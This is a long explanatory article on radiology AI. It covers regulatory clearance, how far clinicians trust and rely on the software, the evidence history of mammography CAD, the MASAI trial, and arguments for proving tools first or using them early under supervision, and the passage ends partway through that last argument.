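# Clinician trust in radiology AI and the use of tools before trust is established

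## What imaging AI does and what it means to trust it

Radiology AI is software that analyses medical images (X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms) and gives its output to the physician who interprets them. The first radiology product on the US regulator's list of AI devices, ImageChecker, dates from 1998, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a life-sciences consultancy. Software of that generation, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to look at again. Most current tools are neural networks, which learn patterns from large collections of images and usually don't show how they reached an answer.

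Clinician trust is a doctor's willingness to rely on the software's output. It matters because in nearly all current uses a doctor still signs the report and can accept or reject what the software contributes. Patients therefore benefit little from an accurate tool if the radiologist ignores it, and most of the harm from inaccurate tools happens when radiologists believe them. How much to trust a tool depends on what kind it is, and the kinds differ more than the label "AI" suggests.

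### From the scanner to the signed report

A physician orders a scan. The radiology information system (RIS) books it, a technologist runs the scanner, and the images go to an archive and viewing system that radiologists call PACS. The scan then joins a worklist, the queue of scans waiting to be read. A radiologist opens it, compares it with the patient's earlier scans, dictates findings and a short conclusion (the "impression"), corrects the text and signs the report. The physician who ordered the scan acts on that report, often without looking at the images.

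Software can be used at almost any of these steps, beginning with the scan itself. René Vidal, an engineering and radiology professor whom Eadicicco interviewed for CNN in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, values AI for producing high-quality MRI scans from fewer measurements, which shortens each patient's time in the machine. The rest of this section covers tools that interpret the finished images.

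Triage software analyses a scan before anyone opens it and, if it finds signs of something urgent, moves the study up the worklist or sends a notification. One recent example looks for damage from ischemic stroke on plain CT scans of the brain. According to the maker's figures in AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*, its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flags) varied with the thickness of the image slices, from 89.2% on thin slices to 85.7% on thick ones.

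Radiologists use detection and diagnosis tools while reading an image. A detection tool searches the image and marks places that deserve a look. A diagnostic tool scores a suspicious finding that the user has already picked out, so it cannot help with a tumour the radiologist never noticed. Some products do both. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the US regulator refuses to treat these types as interchangeable, because testing a search takes different methods from testing a score.

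Risk scores estimate the chance of future disease. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) includes, in its news from late November, software that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer up to five years ahead from digital breast tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. Nobody can check a five-year risk by looking at the image, as a radiologist does when judging whether there is a lump under a detection mark.

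The newest tools write report text. A product called a2z-Drafter detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. According to its maker, a2z Radiology AI, each finding carries a priority category that the worklist can use, and the reporting system can turn the list of findings into draft text. The radiologist still has to review the whole study, but part of the job is now editing. One tool in Europe may go further. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), a short item on a trade news site, describes a September 2026 certification that lets the company Vara report normal breast-screening exams with no direct radiologist review. If that is accurate, the question of whether the reader trusts the tool does not apply to those exams.

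### What a clearance shows, and what it leaves open

In the United States, most of these products need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and nearly all of them get it through a route called 510(k). The maker must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, meaning that the product has the same intended use and no technical differences that raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. A device of low or moderate risk with no comparable device on the market goes through a longer review called De Novo. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply its own clinical evidence. The decision can be as brief as "Substantially Equivalent", which is what the FDA (2026) recorded for Annalise Enterprise, a triage product whose submission it received in November 2025 and decided on the following March.

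The FDA scrutinizes radiology AI before clearing it. In April 2026, it refused a petition to exempt several classes of these products from 510(k) review. Carey recounts that, for one class of CAD product, the agency said it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared over several years, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. For some detection and diagnosis tools, the rules also call for evidence that readers do better with the software than without it. This is real evidence, but it comes from readers working under test conditions and does not show that patients live longer or have fewer needless biopsies. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers found such patient-centred evaluations for three of 1,357 devices.

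The European Union's equivalent is the CE mark. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer places the product in a risk class and prepares technical documentation and a clinical evaluation. For anything above the lowest class, it submits these to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess them. The regulation does not require a randomised trial for this kind of software, and the clinical evaluation can draw on existing data. A product can be certified in the EU without being cleared in the United States. For example, a notified body certified a2z-Drafter in Class IIb, the second-highest class, but the product has no US clearance and is not on sale there.

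A tool's behaviour can change after either permission is granted. At the end of 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", which let a maker describe future updates at the time of clearance and then make them without a new submission. By IntuitionLabs' count, 30 of 295 AI clearances in 2025 included such a plan.

CNN put the number of FDA-authorized AI medical devices at 1,357 in February 2026, including 1,041 for radiology. By September, Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614, including 1,230 for radiology. Of the total, 1,553 had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. By IntuitionLabs' tally, only 181 entries have a 2026 decision date, so part of the increase comes from the FDA adding older decisions. The FDA compiles its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*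 by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is incomplete.

Clearance also doesn't show that a device is being used. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a peer-reviewed study of the list, notes that the records do not measure adoption or benefit to patients. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai, the company behind the failed petition, puts AI's share of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States at around 1%. The company wants lighter regulation and is citing its own petition, so the figure is best treated as a rough claim that AI is used far less than the number of devices implies.

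Radiologists also use AI that has not been cleared. Mesko found no device on the September list that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and draft reports. Yet Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* states that the company's investigational models had drafted findings for nearly 8 million exams by late October 2026, an average of more than 37,000 a day. The drafts were produced under a research protocol for radiologists to review. These are the vendor's own figures, but even if heavily discounted, they mean that radiologists read many exams a day with uncleared software.

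The FDA is still working out how to judge such tools. It has granted "breakthrough" status to report-drafting software from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and, according to a company release, from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That status gives a device priority in review but does not authorise its sale. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative devices. It proposes grading risk on two scales, how independently the software acts and how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output (summarised in Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

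Surveys of doctors need to be read as carefully as device counts. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US physicians' body, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives 81% as the share who use AI in their practices. But AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) breaks that figure down into 72% who had at least one AI tool in their practice and 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. Most of the use was paperwork and reading. Summaries of research and standards of care came first at 39%, followed by discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes at 30%. Assistive diagnosis, which is the closest category to imaging AI but also covers other kinds of diagnosis, was at 17%, up from 12% in 2024. Doctors' use of AI for paperwork is very little evidence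 of whether they would let it overrule them on a brain scan.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is what the doctor does

Researchers who study how people work with automation distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, here whether the doctor's decision follows the AI's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and argue that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people rely on the advice when they should. A person can distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or like a system because it tends to agree with her. Twenty of the experiments recruited novices, so their results apply only loosely to radiologists, though the distinction between trust and reliance applies well enough.

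What patients need is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. That gives four possible outcomes for any one scan:

| | Doctor follows the tool | Doctor overrules the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: the tool flags a bleed and the doctor reports it | Under-reliance: the tool flags a bleed and the doctor dismisses it as an artefact |
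| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the tool misses a bleed and the doctor calls the scan clear | Appropriate reliance: the tool misses a bleed and the doctor finds it |

Nobody in the reading room knows which row of this table applies. The petition to the FDA had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a CAD product went wrong. The agency disagreed, pointing out that a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy, and that for an individual patient, it may become clear whether the product was right only after the misdiagnosis.

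Agreement is a poor measure of reliance as well. If the doctor and the software both call a scan normal, the doctor may have followed the software or may have reached the same view alone. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decide first, see the advice, and then decide again, so that any change of mind is recorded. Hospitals rarely have such a record. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that if a tool is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts its result 99 times in 100, somebody should talk to that radiologist. This cruder check is a sensible way to detect blind acceptance, but it can't confirm good judgement, because a radiologist who accepts exactly 95 results in 100 may be overruling the wrong five.

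The standard terms for how people use automation come from research that long predates deep learning. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined use as an operator's choice to switch automation on or off, misuse as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting it when it would help. They defined abuse as designers and managers automating a task without regard to the effect on the people who must work with the automation. Radiologists who have arrived at work to find a new tool in their worklist will recognize this last situation.

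Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, added the idea that trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trusting a system more than its capability warrants (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trusting it less (distrust) leads to disuse. They also asked how precisely trust reflects differences in capability, and whether it attaches to a particular function or to the whole system. These questions may be more useful for imaging than calibration is, because a tool can deserve a great deal of trust in one of its outputs and very little in another.

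Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 1,000 head scans, 50 of which show bleeding. The tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of scans without bleeding that it correctly leaves unflagged). It catches 45 of the 50 bleeds and misses 5, and it wrongly flags 95 of the 950 scans without bleeding. Of its 140 alerts, 45 are correct, a positive predictive value of 32%. About two in three alerts are wrong, even though the tool classifies 90% of the scans correctly.

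The tool is useful, though a radiologist who meets those alerts every day could easily conclude otherwise. A flag raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 32%, which is a good reason to open that scan first. Of the 860 scans without a flag, only 5 contain a bleed, about 0.6%. Calibrated trust here means doubting any single alert while taking it seriously, and relying much more on the absence of a flag. Even that reliance has a limit, because the five missed bleeds are all in the scans that the radiologist has the least reason to examine closely.

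The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common bleeding is among the patients scanned. With sensitivity and specificity still at 90%, the same tool at an outpatient centre where only 10 scans in 1,000 show bleeding would raise 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, so 92% of its alerts would be wrong. In a trauma unit with 200 bleeds per 1,000 scans, it would raise 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, so most would be right. A radiologist who worked at both sites and trusted the tool's alerts equally at each would be badly calibrated at one of them.

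### What can be missing when a tool arrives

People who complain that hospitals adopt AI "before trust is established" may mean different things. Some mean that hospitals lack evidence that the tool improves diagnosis or patients' outcomes. In its comments on the exemption petition, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote that prospective trials of such devices "remain relatively lacking" and that developers train most imaging models on retrospective data alone.

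A tool can do well in trials and still lack evidence that it works on a particular hospital's patients and scanners. Getting that evidence is called local validation, and the head scan example shows why a published accuracy figure cannot replace it. Local validation costs money, and the American College of Radiology (ACR), the specialty's professional association, told the FDA that US providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. ACR (2026) wrote that large institutions may be able to absorb the work, but that most practices, especially small and community ones, will have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. The main public source on a product's performance is its 510(k) summary, and the FDA cautions that these summaries leave out most of what a manufacturer may have submitted.

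Users may not trust a tool even when there is evidence that it works. They can also trust it well before there is any evidence, because a colleague is enthusiastic or because its alerts happened to be right for a month. Physicians say they want the evidence first. In the AMA survey, 88% rated validation by a trusted entity, with monitoring over time, as important for adopting a tool, while 44% said the same of knowing other physicians who use it. These are survey answers, and physicians may behave differently in the reading room.

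People disagree about what hospitals should do about these gaps. Some think a tool should be shown to work in proper studies, and then on local patients, before it has any part in routine care. Others would use promising tools early, with a radiologist checking every output, because they think supervised use is how a hospital gathers the evidence and how its doctors learn when to believe the software. A third group doubts that doctors should weigh a machine's advice on every scan, and would decide in advance which cases or tasks go to the software, which to the doctor and which to both.

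## The case for proving a tool before routine use

People who want proof first mostly expect imaging AI to turn out useful, but they want its benefit shown before hospitals adopt it. Once a hospital adopts a tool, the burden of proof shifts from its maker to whoever wants to remove it. By then an insurer may be paying a fee for every scan, the software is built into the viewing system, and a radiologist who switches it off and then misses a cancer has to explain that decision. Wide adoption also makes a tool's benefit harder to measure, because few clinics without it are left for comparison.

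Doctors' own experience can't substitute for testing a tool, at least in screening. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year in a population where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer sees 10 cancers a year. If a tool lowered her sensitivity from 85% to 80%, she would miss one extra cancer every two years, and she might never hear about it. She could not notice a change that small, however attentive she was. Across a country that performs tens of millions of mammograms a year, the same change would add up to thousands of missed cancers.

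Joshua Fenton, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, wrote in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) that society should withhold broad investment in new medical technologies "until large-sample assessments prove their real-world effectiveness and justify their costs". His example was CAD, the older mammography software, which is still the best example for his side of the argument.

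### How CAD reached most American mammograms

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. By 2012, in a consortium of registries that also covers younger women, 83% of screening mammograms were digital images read with CAD. The timing suggests that the higher payment was the main cause of the increase, since no study in 2002 was yet big enough to measure whether CAD reduced missed cancers in ordinary practice.

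Fenton and colleagues published the first large test in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, nine years after approval. They studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Within a year of screening, 2,351 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Seven facilities started using CAD during the period, so the team could compare their results after the change with their earlier results and with those of the 36 facilities that never used it.

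After the seven facilities adopted CAD, they recalled 13.2% of women for more tests, up from 10.1%, and performed about a fifth more biopsies, but found almost exactly as many cancers as before. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 cancers occurred among the women screened with CAD, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the rise. The team estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. That cancer might be ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which grow slowly and may never become dangerous. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* quotes Fenton as regretting that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits.

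A second study, in 2011, again found more recalls with CAD and no gain in sensitivity. CAD also did not catch invasive tumours at a smaller size or earlier stage, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a 2023 review.

Lehman and colleagues found that CAD improved none of the measures they studied. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Registries recorded 3,159 cancers among these women. They designed the study to answer a reasonable defence of CAD, that the earlier studies covered its first years, when many clinics still used film and radiologists were still learning how to handle the marks. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference to the results.

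| | Fenton and colleagues: before CAD | Fenton and colleagues: after CAD | Lehman and colleagues: without CAD | Lehman and colleagues: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Biopsies, per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not measured | not measured |

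In both studies, CAD did not help radiologists find more cancers overall. The results differed on false alarms. Fenton found a rise in recalls that did not appear in Lehman's later, digital data, so the rise may have been due to the early product or to radiologists who were new to it.

More worryingly, Lehman and colleagues found lower sensitivity with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%) among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both ways, often because they worked at more than one site. The researchers rightly urge caution about this subgroup result, since neither study was randomised and clinics may have used CAD on harder cases. The safest conclusion is that CAD did very little for most women, at a cost that Lehman and colleagues put at over $400 million a year.

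The use of CAD kept growing after the negative result appeared in one of the most widely read journals in medicine in 2007. Seventeen years after approval, Lehman and colleagues were still asking why insurers paid extra for it, and Fenton was asking Congress to end Medicare's coverage. People who want proof before routine use are concerned about this kind of lock-in.

### Why the early studies had looked better

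The FDA had evidence in 1998, and several early studies were encouraging, but most were tests on selected images. A 2003 test of this kind shows how such a study can mislead even when no one does anything wrong. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been read as negative. In 31 of these cases, the woman was found to have cancer before her next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases instead of 16.9%. Across all 19 readers, this meant 58 more correct calls and 118 more false ones, or about two false recalls for each extra cancer identified, which seems favorable.

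But a quarter of those mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. Among 1,000 ordinary women, detecting 10 percentage points more of the 5 cancers would find half an extra cancer, while recalling 7 points more of the 995 healthy women would add 70 false recalls. That is 140 false recalls for each extra cancer found, close to the 157 recalls that Fenton and colleagues estimated from real clinics. The match is partly luck, as the test used unusually difficult cancers. Still, the rarity of cancer in ordinary screening is enough to make the trade-off a poor one.

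Radiologists also read differently when cancer is rare. In a test where one case in four is a cancer, it makes sense to take every CAD mark seriously. Lehman and colleagues estimated what would happen in a clinic if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic claim for it. For every 1,000 women, it would mark one cancer that the radiologist had missed, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. To benefit, the radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss thousands of others, and most people who dismiss that many get into the habit of it.

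Some early studies did not test radiologists. They measured how often the software marked a known cancer, which did not show whether a radiologist would act on the mark. Others used sequential reading, in which the radiologist records her opinion, turns on CAD, and immediately records whether she has changed her mind. This design is biased in the software's favour. It counts the cancers that CAD adds but leaves out any that radiologists miss because they search less carefully when they know that software will check after them.

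### What stands behind the products on sale now

In *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 100 commercially available products and their scientific evidence*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 European imaging AI products with a CE mark. They found none for 64 of them. They sorted the studies of the other 36 on a six-level scale common in radiology, which runs from technical quality and diagnostic accuracy, through effects on doctors' thinking, treatment choices and patients' health, to costs and benefits to society. Most of the papers went no higher than accuracy, and only 18 of the 100 products had evidence above that level. About half of the papers had a vendor among their authors or funders.

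Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 173 commercially available products and their scientific evidence*, with literature up to March 2023. In three years, the share of products with at least one peer-reviewed study had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence beyond the accuracy level from 18% to 31%. But the share of studies that were prospective had fallen from 19% to 16%, and the share independent of the vendor had also fallen slightly.

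*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 devices approved in the United States, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The documents described a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and stated that none had been done for 24%. Only 8% of the studies were prospective.

This doesn't prove that the products are bad, since a manufacturer may have good unpublished data. But for most of them, a hospital deciding whether to buy would be relying on the same sort of evidence that supported CAD in 1998.

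### A model that learned to recognise the hospital

Accuracy figures can mislead in another way, as one study shows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They then tested the networks on new images from the same two places and on images from a third source, in Indiana.

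Each network's score is its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. A network trained on images from both New York and Maryland scored 0.931 on new images from those places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The reason was that the two training hospitals had very different patients. About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. A model could therefore predict a lot about the diagnosis by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from, without using any information from the lungs. A network trained only to tell the hospitals apart was right more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the markers that technologists place at the edge of the image. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above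 every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia, which was higher than the pneumonia network's AUC in Indiana.

To test this explanation, the team built training sets in which the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, and the gap in the model's performance between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals disappeared. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the shortcut raised the model's score at familiar hospitals, where a developer is most likely to test it, but not in Indiana.

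These were research models, and developers now know about the problem, but they may still miss it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model when outside researchers checked it and found an AUC of 0.63. It was not an imaging tool, but the lesson carries over, because routine use had not revealed the weakness and researchers had to measure the model's performance to find it.

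### MASAI: a trial with 100,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial shows that imaging software can be tested in trials, so asking for them need not amount to rejecting the software. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram independently. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

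In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) reports that at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

Sánchez brings together the three main analyses. The first, a safety check on 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 women, so this reduction leaves about 112, meaning roughly 12 women in 100 had a second reader.

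Finding more cancers at screening is a benefit only if fewer are diagnosed afterwards, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93 women).

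The trial was designed to test non-inferiority. AI reading would pass if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so AI reading narrowly passed. News reports, including Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, led with a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the confidence interval also allows for an 18% increase. The trial showed that radiologists could do a little over half the reading without a large rise in missed cancers, which is enough to be valuable to an overstretched screening programme.

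Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity of 98.5%, but this result also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women. Compared with the control group, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement comes from cancers that would not have surfaced within the two years. Finding these cancers raises the sensitivity figure whether or not it helps the woman. Some are probably tumours that standard reading would have picked up at a later round, and catching those early may well help. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, meaning tumours that would never have harmed her.

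Experts interpret the extra cancers differently. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), calls MASAI a milestone and sees them as a sign of real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint. The panel's reading is plausible, because overdiagnosis is a bigger worry with DCIS than with invasive cancer, but it is still an inference from the type of tumour.

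The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports other limits listed by the researchers. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The cost analysis was still under way. A further problem for US clinics is that most mammograms there already have a single reader, so there is no second reading to save, and MASAI doesn't show what the software would add.

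Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI scores to choose women for an extra scan. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the researchers invited women whose mammograms were negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned consenting women to MRI or no MRI. Over 27 months, they counted advanced cancers, defined as those that appeared between screenings, had an invasive part larger than 15 mm or had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among the women who had the MRI.

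That is a large effect, but the researchers randomised the MRI, not the AI. MRI finds cancers that mammograms miss in many groups of women, so the result shows that the software can pick out women who gain from a scan, but not how much better it is than other ways of choosing them, such as breast density. Even so, following up randomised groups is one of the few ways to find out whether acting on a risk score does any good.

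Without trials, hospitals have to rely on estimates. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses one from researchers who ran an AI model over 30,724 stored Norwegian exams. They calculated that triage by AI score could cut radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The estimate may be right, but it depends on radiologists reading as well under the new system as they did under the old one, when they read those exams.

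### Software that changes before the trial ends

The MASAI trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara, enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and reported its main result in January 2026. By then, researchers in Norway were already comparing version 1.7 with version 2.1. If a trial takes nearly five years and the software gets a new version every year or two, clinics will no longer be buying the tested version when the result comes out.

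The Norwegian comparison suggests that this is less damaging than it sounds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* ran both versions on stored mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers barely changed (44.5% against 45.0%). A hospital could reasonably treat MASAI as evidence about using a score to decide who gets a second reader, and use a study like this one to check that a new version sorts mammograms at least as well as the old one.

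Such a check covers the software but not the people who use it. A version that gave more healthy women a score of 10 would send more mammograms to two readers and reduce the savings. If radiologists came to see the score as nearly infallible, they might read low-scoring mammograms faster than they did in the trial. A small update probably doesn't need a new trial, but a change in what the software does, such as filing normal reports without a radiologist, certainly does.

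Trials can also report in stages. Enrolment in MASAI took 20 months. Most of the data on detection, recalls and workload were available soon after, and only the data on interval cancers took another two years. A health system could require the early results before adopting a tool and make continued use depend on the later ones. Some have gone further and gathered evidence from tools already in use. German researchers did this in the PRAIM study (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), and England's NICE allows it through conditional approvals.

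How long proof takes depends on what people accept as proof. The medical news site MDedge quotes Ferris Hall, the radiologist who wrote the editorial accompanying Fenton's 2007 study, as saying that it took two to three decades of controversy to prove that screening mammography itself saves lives. If software had to be shown to reduce deaths, no current tool would meet the standard and few ever would. Fenton, however, demanded proof of effectiveness in practice, and a result like MASAI's comes close to that.

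The objection is much stronger outside breast screening. MASAI was feasible because mammography screening is large and standardised and looks for one disease, and because the trial took place in a country that can trace who develops cancer later. Few other uses of imaging AI have all these advantages. Nobody could run a trial of 100,000 patients for each of the 182 findings that a2z-Drafter looks for on CT, or for each of the 1,230 radiology devices on the FDA's list. Anyone who wants proof first therefore has to say which tools need a randomised trial. The best candidates are tools that remove a human reader or determine who gets further tests, because their mistakes are the hardest for a doctor to catch. For a tool that only changes the order of the worklist, a careful comparison at several hospitals may be enough.

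### Was CAD simply bad software?

Many people in the field would say that CAD is the wrong precedent because it failed due to inaccuracy, and the speed of its adoption had nothing to do with it. There is a lot of truth in this. Fenton and colleagues noted that CAD put up to four marks on the average mammogram and produced nearly 2,000 false marks for each correct one. In the 2003 test, it marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases but only 5 of the 20 cancers that had left just faint traces on the earlier mammogram, where a radiologist most needs help. The software in MASAI helped radiologists find more cancers with no loss of specificity, which CAD never did in ordinary American practice.

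Poor accuracy explains why CAD didn't work, but not why it took nine years for anyone to publish a study big enough to show it, or why clinics were still using CAD eight years after that. Buyers in 2002 had studies that made CAD look good, much as buyers today have studies that make newer products look good. Some of the newer products are good, and the way to find out which is to test them in practice.

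Evidence also suggests that inaccurate marks were only part of the problem with CAD. According to *AI can mislead radiologists* in AuntMinnieEurope, a group led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, argues that radiologists may have contributed to CAD's failure by relying too much on its marks or second-guessing correct first readings. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible abnormality suspicious if CAD had left it unmarked, and Alberdi and colleagues described a similar effect in 2004. A more accurate tool leaves fewer cancers unmarked, but radiologists may also check it less, so nobody can work out the net effect from the software's accuracy alone.

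A British trial suggests that how clinics used CAD also mattered. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist with CAD. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one radiologist with CAD found 198. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% against 3.4%. So software that added nothing measurable for American radiologists working alone did nearly as well as a second reader in Britain. The programs were not identical, and British radiologists who read for the screening service see far more mammograms than most Americans do. But the British researchers tested the software in the specific job they had chosen for it, while American clinics had already spent six years paying to use it for a different job without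 a comparable trial.

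## The case for early use under supervision

A hospital that waits for a trial also takes a risk with its patients, because they go without a tool that could help them. People who favour early use mostly accept that American clinics adopted CAD too fast, but they object to treating delay as the safe choice. They also think supervised use in real clinics produces evidence that controlled tests can't.

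Fracture detection shows how delaying the use of AI can harm patients. In English urgent care centres, a nurse or emergency doctor usually reads an X-ray first and decides on treatment. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer writes the definitive report, sometimes days or weeks later. Diagnoses are missed or late in around 3% to 10% of cases, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service on which treatments and tests to use. In one study that NICE cites, emergency staff found 74% of fractures on their own and 83% with software, so the software helped them catch about a third of the fractures they would have missed. If it did as well in a centre where staff miss 50 of every 1,000 fractures (5%), about 17 fewer patients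 per 1,000 fractures would go home with an untreated break. If the software works that well, those patients go without the benefit in every year spent waiting for a trial, and nobody records them as harmed by the delay.

Where radiologists are scarce and the software isn't used, patients may wait a long time for any reading of their images. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) describes backlogs of chest X-rays and too few staff to report them. In some areas, lung specialists would not accept a referral for a CT scan until someone had reported the X-ray. Software that reads less accurately than a radiologist could still help these patients by moving worrying images to the front of the queue.

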